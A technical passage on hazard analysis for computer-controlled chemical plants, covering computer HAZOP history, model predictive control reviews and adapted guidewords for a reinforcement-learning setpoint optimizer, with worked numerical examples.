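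A team still needs to write more for the optimizer, but the objection suggests that a longer checklist won't be enough. Primatech prefers to define the intent of each node first and derive the parameters from it. For the cooling-water node, this would lead the team to ask what the spare capacity is for.

### What the team needs in writing

The most useful document is a list of the conditions that the plant's safeguards depend on, written as limits on the setpoints the optimizer can change. In the example plant, the trip works only if the water supply, as a percentage of its design flow, is at least 0.94 times the feed rate, as a percentage of its normal value. At 110% feed, the water supply must be at least 104%. A separate minimum for each setpoint would not capture this condition, because the limit on one depends on the other.

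The team also needs the full reward, with units, every weight, the exact event that triggers each penalty, the discount factor and the number of times each penalty occurred in training. Whoever chose the weights should explain the choice. The team also needs a description of the conditions and equipment failures in the simulator, because they determine the training range, and a statement of what takes over when the optimizer is out of service. On Lademann and colleagues' heating network, the old rule-based control takes over when the storage temperature leaves its limits, which are 45 to 85 °C during production.

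Engineers can also keep the intent readable by using the learning method to adjust an existing document. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune the parameters of a written operating recipe for a polymerization reactor, along with the PID controllers that carry it out. The result is still a recipe, with different numbers, so a HAZOP team can review it step by step like any other.

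Finally, the documents need to cover inputs that change the optimizer's objective. The controller on the heating network reads energy prices, and an optimizer for a chemical plant could do the same. If the electricity price in the example rose from $0.10 to $0.30 per kWh, the water cut would save about $118,000 a year, and the break-even penalty would rise from $4 million to about $12 million. A penalty weight of $5 million, high enough at the old price, would then be too low, even though neither the controller nor the plant had changed.

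## Computer HAZOP and what it assumes about software

In a computer HAZOP (CHAZOP), the team studies the control system itself instead of listing it as one cause among others. Engineers developed the method in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after accidents at plants whose control computers had worked as their programmers intended.

### Accidents at computer-controlled plants

Trevor Kletz, who was a safety adviser at ICI, described the best-known case. A computer controlled a batch reactor, including the valves for the catalyst and for the cooling water to the reactor's condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze its outputs. By chance, catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer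 had only begun to increase the cooling water. The cooling flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air.

The instruction could have meant holding the water valve still or holding the temperature still, which would have required opening the valve. A process HAZOP would have included "less cooling water", but the team would probably have listed a failed pump or a stuck valve as the cause. To find the real cause, somebody would have had to ask what the computer does if an alarm arrives at each stage of the batch.

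*Control*, a chapter of Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?*, contains a simpler example. A low-pressure alarm was supposed to warn if a firefighting water supply was lost. Somebody isolated the supply by mistake, and the pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

In the late 1980s, HSE began logging incidents with computerized plant. Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* reports that about half of the first fifty or so involved software problems, such as an inadequate specification or unauthorized changes to a program. About a third involved misunderstandings between operators and the computer, and about a third involved maintenance. Only a tenth came from faults in the computer hardware. The shares total more than 100%, so some incidents must have had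 more than one cause.

HSE later analyzed 34 control system failures in more detail. The trade article *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'* reports the shares as percentages, which can be converted to numbers of incidents.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
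| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Brazendale (1995) cautions in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that the sample is too small for statistical significance. The sample also extends well beyond chemical plants: FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) mentions amputations, a microwave injury and a listing drilling rig alongside gas releases. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE kept it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and considers its lessons still valid.

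"Specification" probably covers inadequate protection as well as badly written descriptions of the program. In an earlier version of the analysis, from around 1990, Jones's *Computers in Chemical Plant* attributed over 10% of incidents to poor functional specifications and over 30% to poor safety integrity, such as a missing back-up or safety device. Together these come close to the later 44%. If HSE merged the two groups, about three quarters of the "specification" failures were cases of inadequate protection, which nobody would have found by reading the program more carefully.

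### How engineers adapted HAZOP

ICI began with a checklist that, according to Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), it had applied since 1988 to all new computerized controls on its sites. These included programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that often run interlocks and sequences. The questions covered topics such as the power supply and who could change the code. Pumfrey considered them too general for analyzing computer systems.

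In 1991, HSE published guidance by Andow on HAZOP for computer-controlled plants. A year later, Earthy proposed starting with the interfaces between the processor, storage and other devices, and then examining diagrams of how data flow through the software. Earthy suggested no guidewords, but warned that the results are valid only if the diagrams match the system as built.

In 1992, Chudleigh and Catmur presented a more specific method from the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants. It also used data flow diagrams, and included a table of guidewords and the parameters they apply to. The team examined both the data flows and the processing steps between them.

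Burns and Pitblado (1993) proposed three studies: a conventional HAZOP of the plant, a study of the control system's signals and actions using the guidewords "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", and a human-factors study of the information operators receive and the actions they take. Pumfrey found the control system study unclear about whether the team should examine signals inside the program or only those entering and leaving it. The suggested documents include ladder diagrams, the graphical programs that PLCs run, which implies that the team should examine the program's internals in detail.

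The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) backs *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, by Crawley and Tyler. Its chapter *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* distinguishes an "enhanced" HAZOP, which extends the ordinary plant study to the computer, from a CHAZOP, which examines the whole computer system. The chapter also recommends holding hazard study 2 earlier. As Crawley explains in *Identification of Hazards*, this study covers major hazards and precedes the project's approval. Engineers also set the requirements for protective systems at this stage, so holding the study early makes it easier to add the back-ups that were missing in HSE's incidents.

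IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP, lists programmable electronic systems among the method's applications. The edition reprinted as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) notes that teams studying computer-based systems will usually examine information instead of material. Besides the seven standard guidewords, it offers "early", "late", "before" and "after". It also requires an accurate and complete description of the design, because a team considers only the parts that appear there. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition describes HAZOP as a way of identifying risks, not hazards as in the older edition, but this should not change how process plants use the method.

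In a summary in IChemE's *Hazards Process Safety Conference Programme* for November 2024, Harvey Dearden of the firm SISSuite calls the scope and method of CHAZOP "rather confused", with different practitioners urging different approaches. Dearden proposes Common Cause Control HazOp, or C3HazOp, a narrower study meant to reduce the workload and keep participants engaged, and has run pilot studies of it at a user's plant. As the name suggests, it concentrates on failures that affect several control functions at once. That would suit the learned optimizer, which can get six setpoints wrong together.

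### A study of the example plant

Suppose the company running the example plant wants a full CHAZOP of its control system, including the learned optimizer. The team could do this in five steps, choosing guidewords from the methods above.

**Hardware and power.** The main guidewords are "no" and "part of". For each computer, input card and power supply, the team asks what the plant would lose if it failed. If one card carries both the reactor temperature and the jacket's water flow, its failure removes two readings that an operator would use to check each other. The team asks separately about restart, because when power returns after two minutes, a loop may start in automatic or manual, and with its last setpoint or a default one.

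Burns and Pitblado's guide words "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" fit signals. A typical temperature transmitter with a range of 0 to 200 °C sends 4 mA at 0 °C and 20 mA at 200 °C. A broken wire gives 0 mA, which the DCS can recognize as a fault. A transmitter that reads 5 °C too low sends a current only 0.4 mA too small, which looks normal. Bondavalli and Simoncini, whose classification Pumfrey reviews, call a wrong value "coarse" if the receiver can detect the error and "subtle" if it cannot. A frozen reading is also subtle, unless the DCS checks whether the value still fluctuates.

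**Communications.** The link between the optimizer and the DCS can fail completely, but the guide words "late", "part of" and "as well as" help find less obvious problems. Late setpoints may be based on measurements that are ten minutes old. If the optimizer sends its setpoints one by one, the DCS may receive a higher feed setpoint without the higher water setpoint that should go with it. "As well as" could mean that the main computer and its standby both write setpoints.

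**Software functions and sequences.** The timing guidewords matter most here, along with words that Crawley suggests for batch processes, such as "incomplete" and "wrong order". Crawley gives the example of a pair of filters whose eight valves can be open or closed in 256 combinations. Checking them all would take far too long, so Crawley recommends starting from a defined procedure and asking what happens if someone departs from it. A start-up program for the example plant might open the cooling water, fill the reactor and then heat it. The team would ask what happens if the program starts heating before it opens the cooling water. With Kletz's reactor in mind, they would also ask at each step what the program does if an unrelated alarm sounds.

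**Operator interface.** The team looks for information and actions that are missing or wrong. For example, if an operator puts the cooling-water loop in manual at a low flow but the screen still shows the optimizer's setpoint, the next shift may believe that the flow is normal. The team should also ask how operators learn that the optimizer has stopped, because steady setpoints look the same whether or not a computer is still calculating them.

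### Questions that carry over unchanged

Most of these questions concern the equipment and people around the program. Wiring diagrams, the DCS configuration and operating procedures show how the plant handles a lost signal, a restart or a change of mode, whether the controller is a written program or a neural network. To analyze a frozen reading, the team can assume the worst outcome or run the network with that input held constant.

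One such question for the example plant is: *What happens if the optimizer's computer stops while it is changing the feed rate?*

Suppose the plant runs overnight at 80% of its normal feed, with the cooling-water supply at 80% of its design flow. In the morning the optimizer raises both by one percentage point a minute, and after seven minutes its computer stops. The DCS holds both setpoints at 87%. This is safe for now, because the high-temperature trip needs a water supply of at least 0.94 × 87%, or about 82%. An operator then raises the feed to 100% by hand to meet the day's production target. The trip now needs 94%, but the water supply is still at 87%, so after a trip the reactor would keep heating up at first.

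The team can work this out without knowing the network's weights. As in Kletz's reactor, holding the outputs constant is safe only while nothing else changes, so the DCS should return the water supply to its design flow whenever the optimizer stops.

Version errors carry over too, but a learned controller has more files that can be out of date, including the weights and the constants that scale each measurement before it enters the network. If maintenance staff replace a transmitter with a range of 0 to 200 °C with one for 0 to 150 °C and nobody updates the scaling, the controller will receive wrong temperatures. At 120 °C the new transmitter sends 80% of its full signal, which the old scaling converts to 160 °C. Around 1990, Jones was concerned about suppliers who could change a plant's code remotely, sometimes from another country. A supplier who retrains an optimizer and sends new weights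 raises the same concern.

The plant can compare checksums, short numbers calculated from the files, to confirm that it is running the version the team reviewed, but a checksum does not show what a change will do. An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a ladder diagram rung by rung. Retraining changes nearly all the weights, and a list of the differences would mean nothing to a reviewer.

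### Questions that need someone to follow the logic

Another question for the example plant is: *Can the optimizer ever raise the feed without supplying enough cooling water for the trip to work?*

If the optimizer were a written program, an engineer would look for every line that sets the cooling-water supply. Suppose there are three, for normal operation, start-up and an energy-saving mode, and the program then applies

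water = max(water, 0.94 × feed)

after each of them, with both quantities as percentages. The answer is no, and it takes a few minutes to find. If the line is missing from the energy-saving mode, the team has found the hazard and knows when it can occur.

Software fault tree analysis, which Leveson and Harvey described in 1983, does this more formally. The analyst starts from a dangerous output and works backward through the code to find the conditions that could produce it, discarding branches that require contradictory conditions. If no branch remains, the code cannot produce that output. Leveson and Harvey applied the method to an assembly-language program of about 1,250 lines and found failure modes that nobody had considered. Pumfrey points out that the method is laborious even for ordinary code, because a loop needs a new subtree for each pass.

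A neural network has no line of code that sets the cooling-water supply. In a common design, each unit is either on or off for a given set of measurements, so a small network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns. Many never occur, but far too many remain for a person to trace by hand.

The team can test the network instead. A single test in which the feed is too high for the water supply would show that a violation is possible, but passing tests cannot show that it is impossible. If a million randomly chosen conditions produce no violation, the violation rate is below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The optimizer makes 525,600 decisions a year, so that bound still allows about 1.6 violations a year. The bound holds only if the plant meets the same mix of conditions as the tests.

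CHAZOP teams do not read whole conventional programs either. Jones wrote that engineers could follow such programs "in theory", and Brazendale considers it impossible to test a computer-based system fully. Plants also buy control software whose code they never see. But with a written program, an engineer can read only the part that affects cooling water. The learned optimizer has no such part, because all six of its setpoints come from largely the same weights.

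How much of a CHAZOP still works on a learned controller therefore depends on the version. ICI's questions about power supplies and control of code still apply. In Chudleigh and Catmur's method, the team can still examine the data flows into and out of the network, but not the processing step between them. If Burns and Pitblado meant the team to read ladder diagrams, that part of their study cannot be done, because a network has none. The guideword "wrong" still applies to a setpoint, but it gives the team little help in thinking of how a network could get the setpoint wrong.

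HSE's incidents suggest that the questions that still apply to learned controllers are the more important ones. Only 5 of the 34 incidents fell under design and implementation, the category that would contain most programming errors. Missing protection, later changes and poor maintenance can affect a learned controller as easily as a programmed one. However, the engineers at those plants could read and correct their programs, which may be why so few errors led to incidents. The survey doesn't show how many such incidents there would have been if nobody could read the code.

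*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues more broadly that the assumptions about accident causes behind tools such as HAZOP are no longer complete for plants that rely heavily on computers. IEC 61882 partly acknowledges this, warning that HAZOP examines parts individually, while serious hazards sometimes arise from interactions between them.

The team can address the cooling-water question by asking the control engineer to add the limit water ≥ 0.94 × feed to the DCS, where it applies to whatever setpoints the optimizer writes. The team can then check one readable line instead of the network, provided that the limit is right and the water loop can deliver the flow.

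## Hazard reviews of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) presents a HAZOP team with the same main difficulty as a learned optimizer, which is that one error can make several setpoints wrong at once. It also relies on a model fitted to plant data. Refineries have used MPC since about 1980, so the questions engineers ask about it are the nearest precedent for reviewing a learned controller.

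### How an MPC chooses its moves

An MPC project starts with step tests. Engineers raise one setpoint, hold the others still, record how each measurement responds, and fit a simple curve to each response. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, describe a common choice with only three constants:

y(t) = K · Δu · (1 − e^(−(t−θ)/τ)) for t > θ

Here Δu is the size of the step, K is the gain (the final change in the measurement per unit of step), θ is the delay before the measurement responds, and τ is the time constant. Suppose one extra tonne of reboiler steam per hour in the example plant eventually raises the temperature at the column base by 4 °C, with a delay of 3 minutes and a time constant of 15 minutes. After 18 minutes the temperature has risen by 63% of the 4 °C, or about 2.5 °C. Forbes and colleagues prefer such models, even if they are somewhat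 less accurate, because people who are not control specialists can check them. For example, a negative gain would be an obvious mistake, because more steam must heat the column.

The controller adds up the responses to all past and planned moves to predict each measurement. It then solves a problem like this one:

minimize Σₖ Σⱼ qⱼ (ŷⱼ(k) − rⱼ)² + Σₖ Σᵢ sᵢ Δuᵢ(k)² + ρ Σⱼ εⱼ²

subject to, at every future step k,

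- uᵢ,min ≤ uᵢ(k) ≤ uᵢ,max
- |Δuᵢ(k)| ≤ Δuᵢ,max
- yⱼ,min − εⱼ ≤ ŷⱼ(k) ≤ yⱼ,max + εⱼ, with εⱼ ≥ 0

The inputs uᵢ are the setpoints that the MPC writes, and Δuᵢ(k) is the change in input i at step k. The outputs yⱼ are the measurements it controls, ŷⱼ(k) is the prediction for output j, and rⱼ is its target. The weight qⱼ penalizes predicted error, and sᵢ penalizes movement. The slack variable εⱼ is the amount by which the plan breaks an output limit, and the large number ρ penalizes it heavily. Johansen's *Towards Dependable Embedded Model Predictive Control* explains that without slack variables, a large disturbance can leave no plan that meets every limit, and the software then returns no usable move. Limits on the inputs can stay strict because the MPC sets the inputs itself.

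With one input, one output and one move, the solution is Δu = qKe / (qK² + s), where e is the error. If the column base is 2 °C too cold, K is 4 and q is 1, the MPC adds 0.5 t/h of steam when s is 0 and 0.25 t/h when s is 16. Forbes and colleagues found that they had to change the movement weight s tenfold to get a clearly different response, so tuning takes a lot of trial and error.

Most industrial packages first calculate where the plant should settle. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) formulates this stage as minimizing Σᵢ cᵢΔuᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of raising input i. The change in each output is Δyⱼ = Σᵢ KⱼᵢΔuᵢ, and every variable has limits. Because the objective and constraints are linear, the cheapest solution lies at the limits. If the limits conflict, the software drops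 the lowest-ranked output and solves the problem again, repeating this until a solution exists.

### The published record

Operating companies seem to publish almost no hazard reviews of their working MPCs, and general guidance offers little help. *Guidelines for Safe Automation of Chemical Processes* (2016), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), has headings for controller selection and management of change but none for advanced or supervisory control. The section headings of the *Guide to Advanced Control Systems* (2013), from the American Petroleum Institute (API), cover justification, design and maintenance but not hazard review. Either document may cover hazards under a broader heading.

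HSE is more specific and asks engineers to consider how the plant behaves when a processor fails at any level, including the supervisory one, or when communications fail, and to keep the resulting demands on the protective systems low. In the United States, OSHA's *MOC System Design*, training material on management of change, includes computerized control systems among the changes that a plant's review procedure should cover, so a new MPC would go through the same procedure as a new pump.

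Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, used a HAZOP to write a constraint for an MPC system. They simulated three deviations in a styrene polymerization reactor, such as hotter feed, and found that each one heated the reactor. They then added this limit to the economic layer above the MPC:

200 (T/323.5)² + 100 (T_c/305.2)² + 25 (η/3.89)² ≤ 320

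T is the reactor temperature and T_c the jacket temperature, both in kelvin, and η is the viscosity of the product. When the feed was 4 K too hot, the reactor reached about 331.5 K without the controller and about 321 K with it. The test compared no controller with an MPC that included the constraint, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from the constraint.

Some arithmetic raises doubts about the limit itself. At the reference values the left side equals 325, which is already too high. Heating the reactor by 8 K adds 10, but according to Marques and Alvarez's own HAZOP table, heating also makes the polymer less viscous. A 20% fall in viscosity subtracts 9, so the left side may barely change as the reactor heats up. A reviewer can find these problems with a calculator because the limit is written down.

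Incident reports rarely seem to name an MPC as a cause. *Operation Safety of Fluid Catalytic Cracking Process Via Model Predictive Control* (2019) simulates an accident at a refinery in Torrance, California, but tests MPC as a remedy. The rarity of reports that name an MPC is some evidence that the layers beneath it catch its errors, but the evidence is weak because an investigator who finds a stuck valve and a high feed rate may never ask what set the feed rate.

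The practice mostly relies on those layers. Johansen writes that companies could run MPC on ordinary office-type computers because the basic loops and the safety system already made plants safe, and that the dependability of the MPC itself received "only modest attention" in many applications.

### What engineers ask about an MPC

Guidance and practitioners' articles are scattered, but they contain a fairly consistent set of questions. The questions are easiest to follow if an MPC takes over the learned optimizer's six setpoints in the example plant.

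**How far and how fast can each setpoint move?** The MPC's configuration sets these limits, and engineers commonly repeat them in the DCS as clamps so that a corrupted message cannot exceed them. A configured limit can be too loose to have any effect. In Marques and Alvarez's controller, the flow of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, may range from 0.015 to 0.07, but the largest allowed move is 0.1, so the flow can cross its whole range in one step.

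When a measurement fails, an MPC can drop the affected variable and keep controlling the rest. Forbes and colleagues warn that the remaining setpoints may then move in unexpected ways, especially in a large controller. Suppose the example plant's MPC protects its spare cooling by keeping the jacket valve at most 71% open. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening, this is the same condition as water ≥ 0.94 × feed. When the valve-position signal fails and the MPC drops it, its calculation no longer includes a constraint that keeps the water supply up. Pumping costs money, so the MPC lowers the supply until it reaches another limit. If the clamp on the supply is 80%, the trip will no longer work as designed.

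A watchdog timer is a common way to detect that the MPC has stopped. The MPC increases a counter in the DCS every minute, and if the counter doesn't change for, say, three minutes, the DCS takes back the setpoints and sounds an alarm. The counter shows only that the program is running, even if the optimization is failing. Johansen notes that optimization software returns codes that indicate a failed solution, so the counter should advance only after a successful one. Perry (2019), in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, also recommends an alarm in the DCS when the MPC stops controlling a variable.

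*UFC 3-430-11*, a set of US design criteria, requires a digital controller without a backup to hold its last output, switch to manual and send an alarm when it fails. An MPC that drops out leaves the plant close to its limits. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, people find it very hard to run a plant at five or ten limits at once and normally keep a larger margin. An engineer quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* adds that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the setpoints themselves. Both are further reasons for the DCS to step back to safer setpoints instead of holding the last ones.

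Operators can usually switch the MPC off, and at most sites they can also change its limits. Boder's *Switching off* describes a refinery optimizer that did nothing because operators had gradually narrowed nearly every limit. Tight limits can also reverse the direction in which the MPC moves an input, as one badly chosen output limit does in an example by Elnawawi and colleagues. On a real plant, this might mean cutting the feed or using more steam. HSE wants control systems to prevent or verify operator commands that could place a demand on the protective system, and a new MPC limit can be such a command. A few sites lock some limits. Boder points out that this forces engineers to fix the underlying problem, though it also leaves good operators less freedom.

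Engineers find errors in an MPC model by comparing its predictions with what the plant does and by checking its gains against physics. Boder's example is gains that do not balance mass because of meter errors. If an extra 10 t/h enters the example plant's column, and the model predicts 6 t/h more from the bottom and 3 t/h more from the top, the prediction leaves 1 t/h unaccounted for. Control Global's *Model Predictive Control* mentions models with the wrong sign. Perry also treats narrow limits on an input as a warning, because operators often use them to stop bad moves that a poor model causes.

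A reviewer can estimate how much gain error the controller tolerates. The estimates here use the single-move steam example and assume that each move takes full effect before the next. Without a movement penalty, the MPC corrects the error as long as the true gain is less than twice the fitted one. With s at 16, the true gain can be almost four times the fitted one. If the fitted gain has the wrong sign, every correction makes the error worse until the setpoint reaches its clamp.

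### The same questions for a learned optimizer

In IChemE's *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), a summary of a roundtable, one participant called MPC an early machine learning success in the process industries. But an MPC learns only its plant model from data. Its limits and objective are written down, so a review team can consult them directly.

| Review question | MPC | Learned optimizer |
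|---|---|---|
| Limits on each setpoint and its rate | In the configuration and the DCS clamps | In the DCS clamps |
| Dropout | Watchdog; DCS takes over | Same |
| Operator override | Switch off or change limits | Switch off; limits can change only in the DCS |
| Bad measurement | Drop the variable and solve again | Feed in a substitute value and test the result |
| Model error | Compare predictions with the plant | Compare the training simulator with the plant |
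| Where the plant settles | Solve the steady-state stage | Run the simulator until it settles, if it does |
| Which limit gives way first | Read the ranking | No ranking; only test results |
| Reason for a particular move | Look up the active limits and gains | Nothing to look up |

The first three questions transfer almost unchanged because their answers are found in the DCS. The cooling-water condition is a partial exception. In an MPC, engineers can write water ≥ 0.94 × feed as a strict limit on two inputs, and the MPC then calculates the other setpoints subject to that limit. If only the DCS enforces the condition, the learned optimizer may keep outputting a lower water setpoint than the DCS applies, unless its training included the same limit.

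The next three need a new form. The network expects all 40 measurements, so somebody has to decide what it receives when one fails, such as the last good value. There are 40 single failures and 780 pairs, which a simulator can run through easily. The optimizer gives no predictions to check, so the question of model error applies to the simulator instead. Engineers can feed it the setpoints that the plant receives and watch whether the two drift apart.

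A team can also step-test the controller itself by raising one measurement slightly and recording how the six setpoints change. Repeating this for all 40 measurements gives 240 sensitivities, which vary with the operating point. They are harder to judge than an MPC's gains, because no law of physics fixes how much a controller should raise the reflux when a temperature rises by a degree. Some are still worth checking. For example, if the network raises the feed setpoint when the reactor gets hotter, the team has probably found a fault.

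Inspecting the learned optimizer does not answer the last two questions. An MPC adds the current gap between measurement and prediction to its later predictions, so it normally removes a lasting error if its limits allow. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning has no built-in way to guarantee either this correction or stability.

An MPC with a neural network as its plant model falls in between. The limits, the ranking and the prediction check remain, but the gains vary with the operating point, so no single table can list them. The roundtable's participants thought that holding a HAZOP with the AI developer present was promising for any such system, but that it might be difficult to repeat at scale because it takes so much of the developer's time.

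### How readable a large MPC is

Many people who work with large MPCs cannot explain the controllers' moves either. Elnawawi and colleagues describe an MPC on the catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby refinery in Canada with 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 controlled ones, so its gain table can have up to 2,816 entries. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) found that operators' displays relied on tables of numbers, and Elnawawi and colleagues found the same nearly twenty years later. Much of the optimization software is proprietary, and Johansen considers it more or less a black box.

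Even a small MPC can confuse operators. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper dryer with two steam pressures and two moisture targets. When one pressure reaches its maximum, the MPC lets the first moisture drift off target to bring the second closer to its target. This is correct, but an operator used to single loops may think the controller has overreacted. Some operators switch an MPC off whenever they do not understand it, and others leave everything to it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) attributes the eventual failure of many MPC systems to problems that are hard to diagnose.

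The mathematics also supports the objection. With a linear model and fixed limits, an MPC uses one linear formula for each set of active limits. A neural network built from on-off units also switches between linear formulas, and Braniff and Tian were able to initialize one of their agents as an exact copy of an MPC. If an MPC has six inputs and ten outputs, and each can be free, at its minimum or at its maximum, it has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations of active limits. Most can never occur, but nobody reviews the rest individually.

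A reviewer of an MPC does not need to list the combinations, because the strict input limits apply in all of them, provided the software solves the problem correctly. After a strange move, an engineer can solve the same problem again, see which limits were active, remove one and see whether the move disappears. With a learned optimizer, the engineer can repeat the move and vary the measurements, but there is no list of limits to test in this way. This advantage of MPC depends on having an engineer who can do the analysis, and Perry reports that many plants have fewer such engineers than they used to.

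Perry advises building smaller controllers, which are easier to operate and repair, and this applies to learned controllers too. A network that reads ten measurements and writes two setpoints has 20 sensitivities at each operating point instead of 240.

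## Deviations that can be listed for a neural controller

A reviewer can draw most questions about an MPC from its written limits and rankings. A neural network has nothing comparable to read, so a HAZOP team has to bring its own list of ways the network could go wrong. Researchers have published several such lists since the early 2000s, mostly for engines and vehicles.

### Early criteria from York

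In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly call Lisboa's *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks* (HSE, 2001) an extensive review. They write that neural networks in safety-related applications had been used only to advise people, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe.

Kurd and Kelly describe two existing ways to search for failures, a software version of HAZOP and functional failure analysis. In functional failure analysis, which comes from aviation, the analyst asks what happens if a system fails to provide one of its functions or provides it incorrectly. One function of the example plant's learned optimizer is to set the cooling-water supply, so the analyst would ask what happens if it writes no setpoint or an incorrect one. The analyst can ask both questions without seeing the weights,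 but "incorrect" helps the team as little as the CHAZOP guideword "wrong".

Kurd and Kelly then propose four criteria that a network should meet in a safety-critical role. Each implies a type of failure.

| Criterion | Example of a failure in the example plant |
|---|---|
| The network computes the desired function, or a safe part of it | The optimizer raises the feed when the reactor gets hotter |
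| Its behavior is predictable and repeatable | After retraining on summer data, the optimizer handles cold cooling water badly |
| It tolerates faults in its inputs | A broken temperature transmitter makes the optimizer raise the feed |
| It does not create hazardous outputs | The optimizer sets the feed to 110% and the cooling water to 85% |

The third criterion depends on what counts as a fault, which Kurd and Kelly define as an input outside the specified set. This definition works for a thermometer that reads 500 °C, but less well if engineers specify the set as a separate range for each measurement. Suppose the training simulator covered warm cooling water only with a clean condenser, and cool water only with a fouled one. Warm water with a fouled condenser would pass the check, because each condition is within its range, even though the network was never trained on that combination.

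The criteria were only a proposal, but Kurd and Kelly went on to design a network to meet them. It stores its knowledge as fuzzy rules, which are if-then statements that use degrees ("fairly hot") instead of sharp thresholds. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), Kurd and Kelly explain that a hazard analysis supplies the constraints that keep the network safe while it learns. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), they report trying the approach on a simulated aircraft engine, where the network adapted as the engine degraded. The fuzzy rules again give a HAZOP team something to read, but only if the designers choose this kind of network at the start, so the approach does not help a team reviewing an ordinary network that has already been trained.

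### HILLS and the steps of training

Many of a network's faults arise before it is installed, for example in its training data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method for finding these faults that divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each. The system level covers the machine and its main parts, much as an ordinary HAZOP would. The life-cycle level covers data collection, training and installation. The inner level covers the layers of the network.

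Qi and colleagues applied HILLS to an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock without a pilot. A neural network detects objects in the camera images, and the vehicle uses their positions to plan its path. Most of the study's eleven nodes have a counterpart in the example plant.

| Level | Nodes in the vehicle study | Closest counterparts for the learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission | Operators; sensors and computers; link to the DCS |
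| Life cycle | Data collection; labeling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation | Choice of simulator scenarios; reward; scaling of measurements; training settings; loading of new weights; no counterpart for localisation |
| Inner | Feature extraction; object detection | Layers of the network |

Three of the standard guidewords needed new meanings at the life-cycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data instead of fluid, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Five other guidewords are new. "Wrong" applies to settings and data values, "incomplete" to data values, and "invalid" to data that may conflict with other components. "Perturbed" means that an attacker has altered the data, and "incapable" means that people cannot label part of it.

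One row at the system level lists the deviation "no action", in which the current pushes the vehicle around and the hazard is an erratic path. One cause is a camera that briefly sends no data, and one safeguard is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the life-cycle level, the deviation "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because it cannot cause an accident until the network controls something.

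The life-cycle level is the most useful for the learned optimizer. Applying "less" to the simulator scenarios could prompt the team to ask which equipment failures the simulator left out, such as the loop failures without which the runaway penalty has no effect. Applying "part of" to the reward could lead the team to notice that the reward gives no credit for spare cooling. "Incapable" has little use because reinforcement learning needs no labels.

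The inner level is much harder to apply. Qi and colleagues make each layer a node in networks of up to five layers, and group the layers of larger networks into blocks. In a vision network, a block has at least a rough purpose, such as extracting features from the image. Their sample rows for that block include "wrong extracting", caused by an unsuitable filter size. In the optimizer, nobody has stated what the second layer should calculate, so the team has no design intent for the layer to deviate from.

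HILLS also lets the team skip the inner level if it has found and mitigated all hazards at the other two levels. That is a sensible way to save effort, but a team cannot know that it has found every hazard.

The vehicle's motion planner, which used reinforcement learning, was the closest match to a learned plant controller. Qi and colleagues left it out for lack of space, so they tested the new guidewords only on vision. They also did not measure whether HILLS finds hazards that an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle would miss. They acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective. This can break the links between levels, which depend on the same word appearing at both. "No action" at the system level links to "no localisation" below it, but a team that wrote "failed localisation" would lose the link.

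### Guidewords from an HSE scientist

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts four methods that industry already uses, including HAZOP and LOPA. Chambers works in HSE's science division, but the work is not HSE policy. The test case is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory, with an AI making all its steering and speed decisions. The sample HAZOP worksheet has five new guidewords.

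| Guideword | Example from the factory vehicle | Possible counterpart in the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It takes a reflective floor for open space | The optimizer takes a failed temperature sensor for cold cooling water |
| Bias amplification | It overlooks dark objects | The optimizer handles winter poorly because training contained mostly summer conditions |
| Overconfidence | It attempts a risky move near an obstacle | None, because the network gives setpoints without a confidence score |
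| Drift | Its movements become erratic over time | The condenser fouls until the plant no longer behaves like the simulator |
| Generalisation failure | It does not respond properly to a new arrangement of obstacles | The optimizer meets warm water and a fouled condenser together for the first time |

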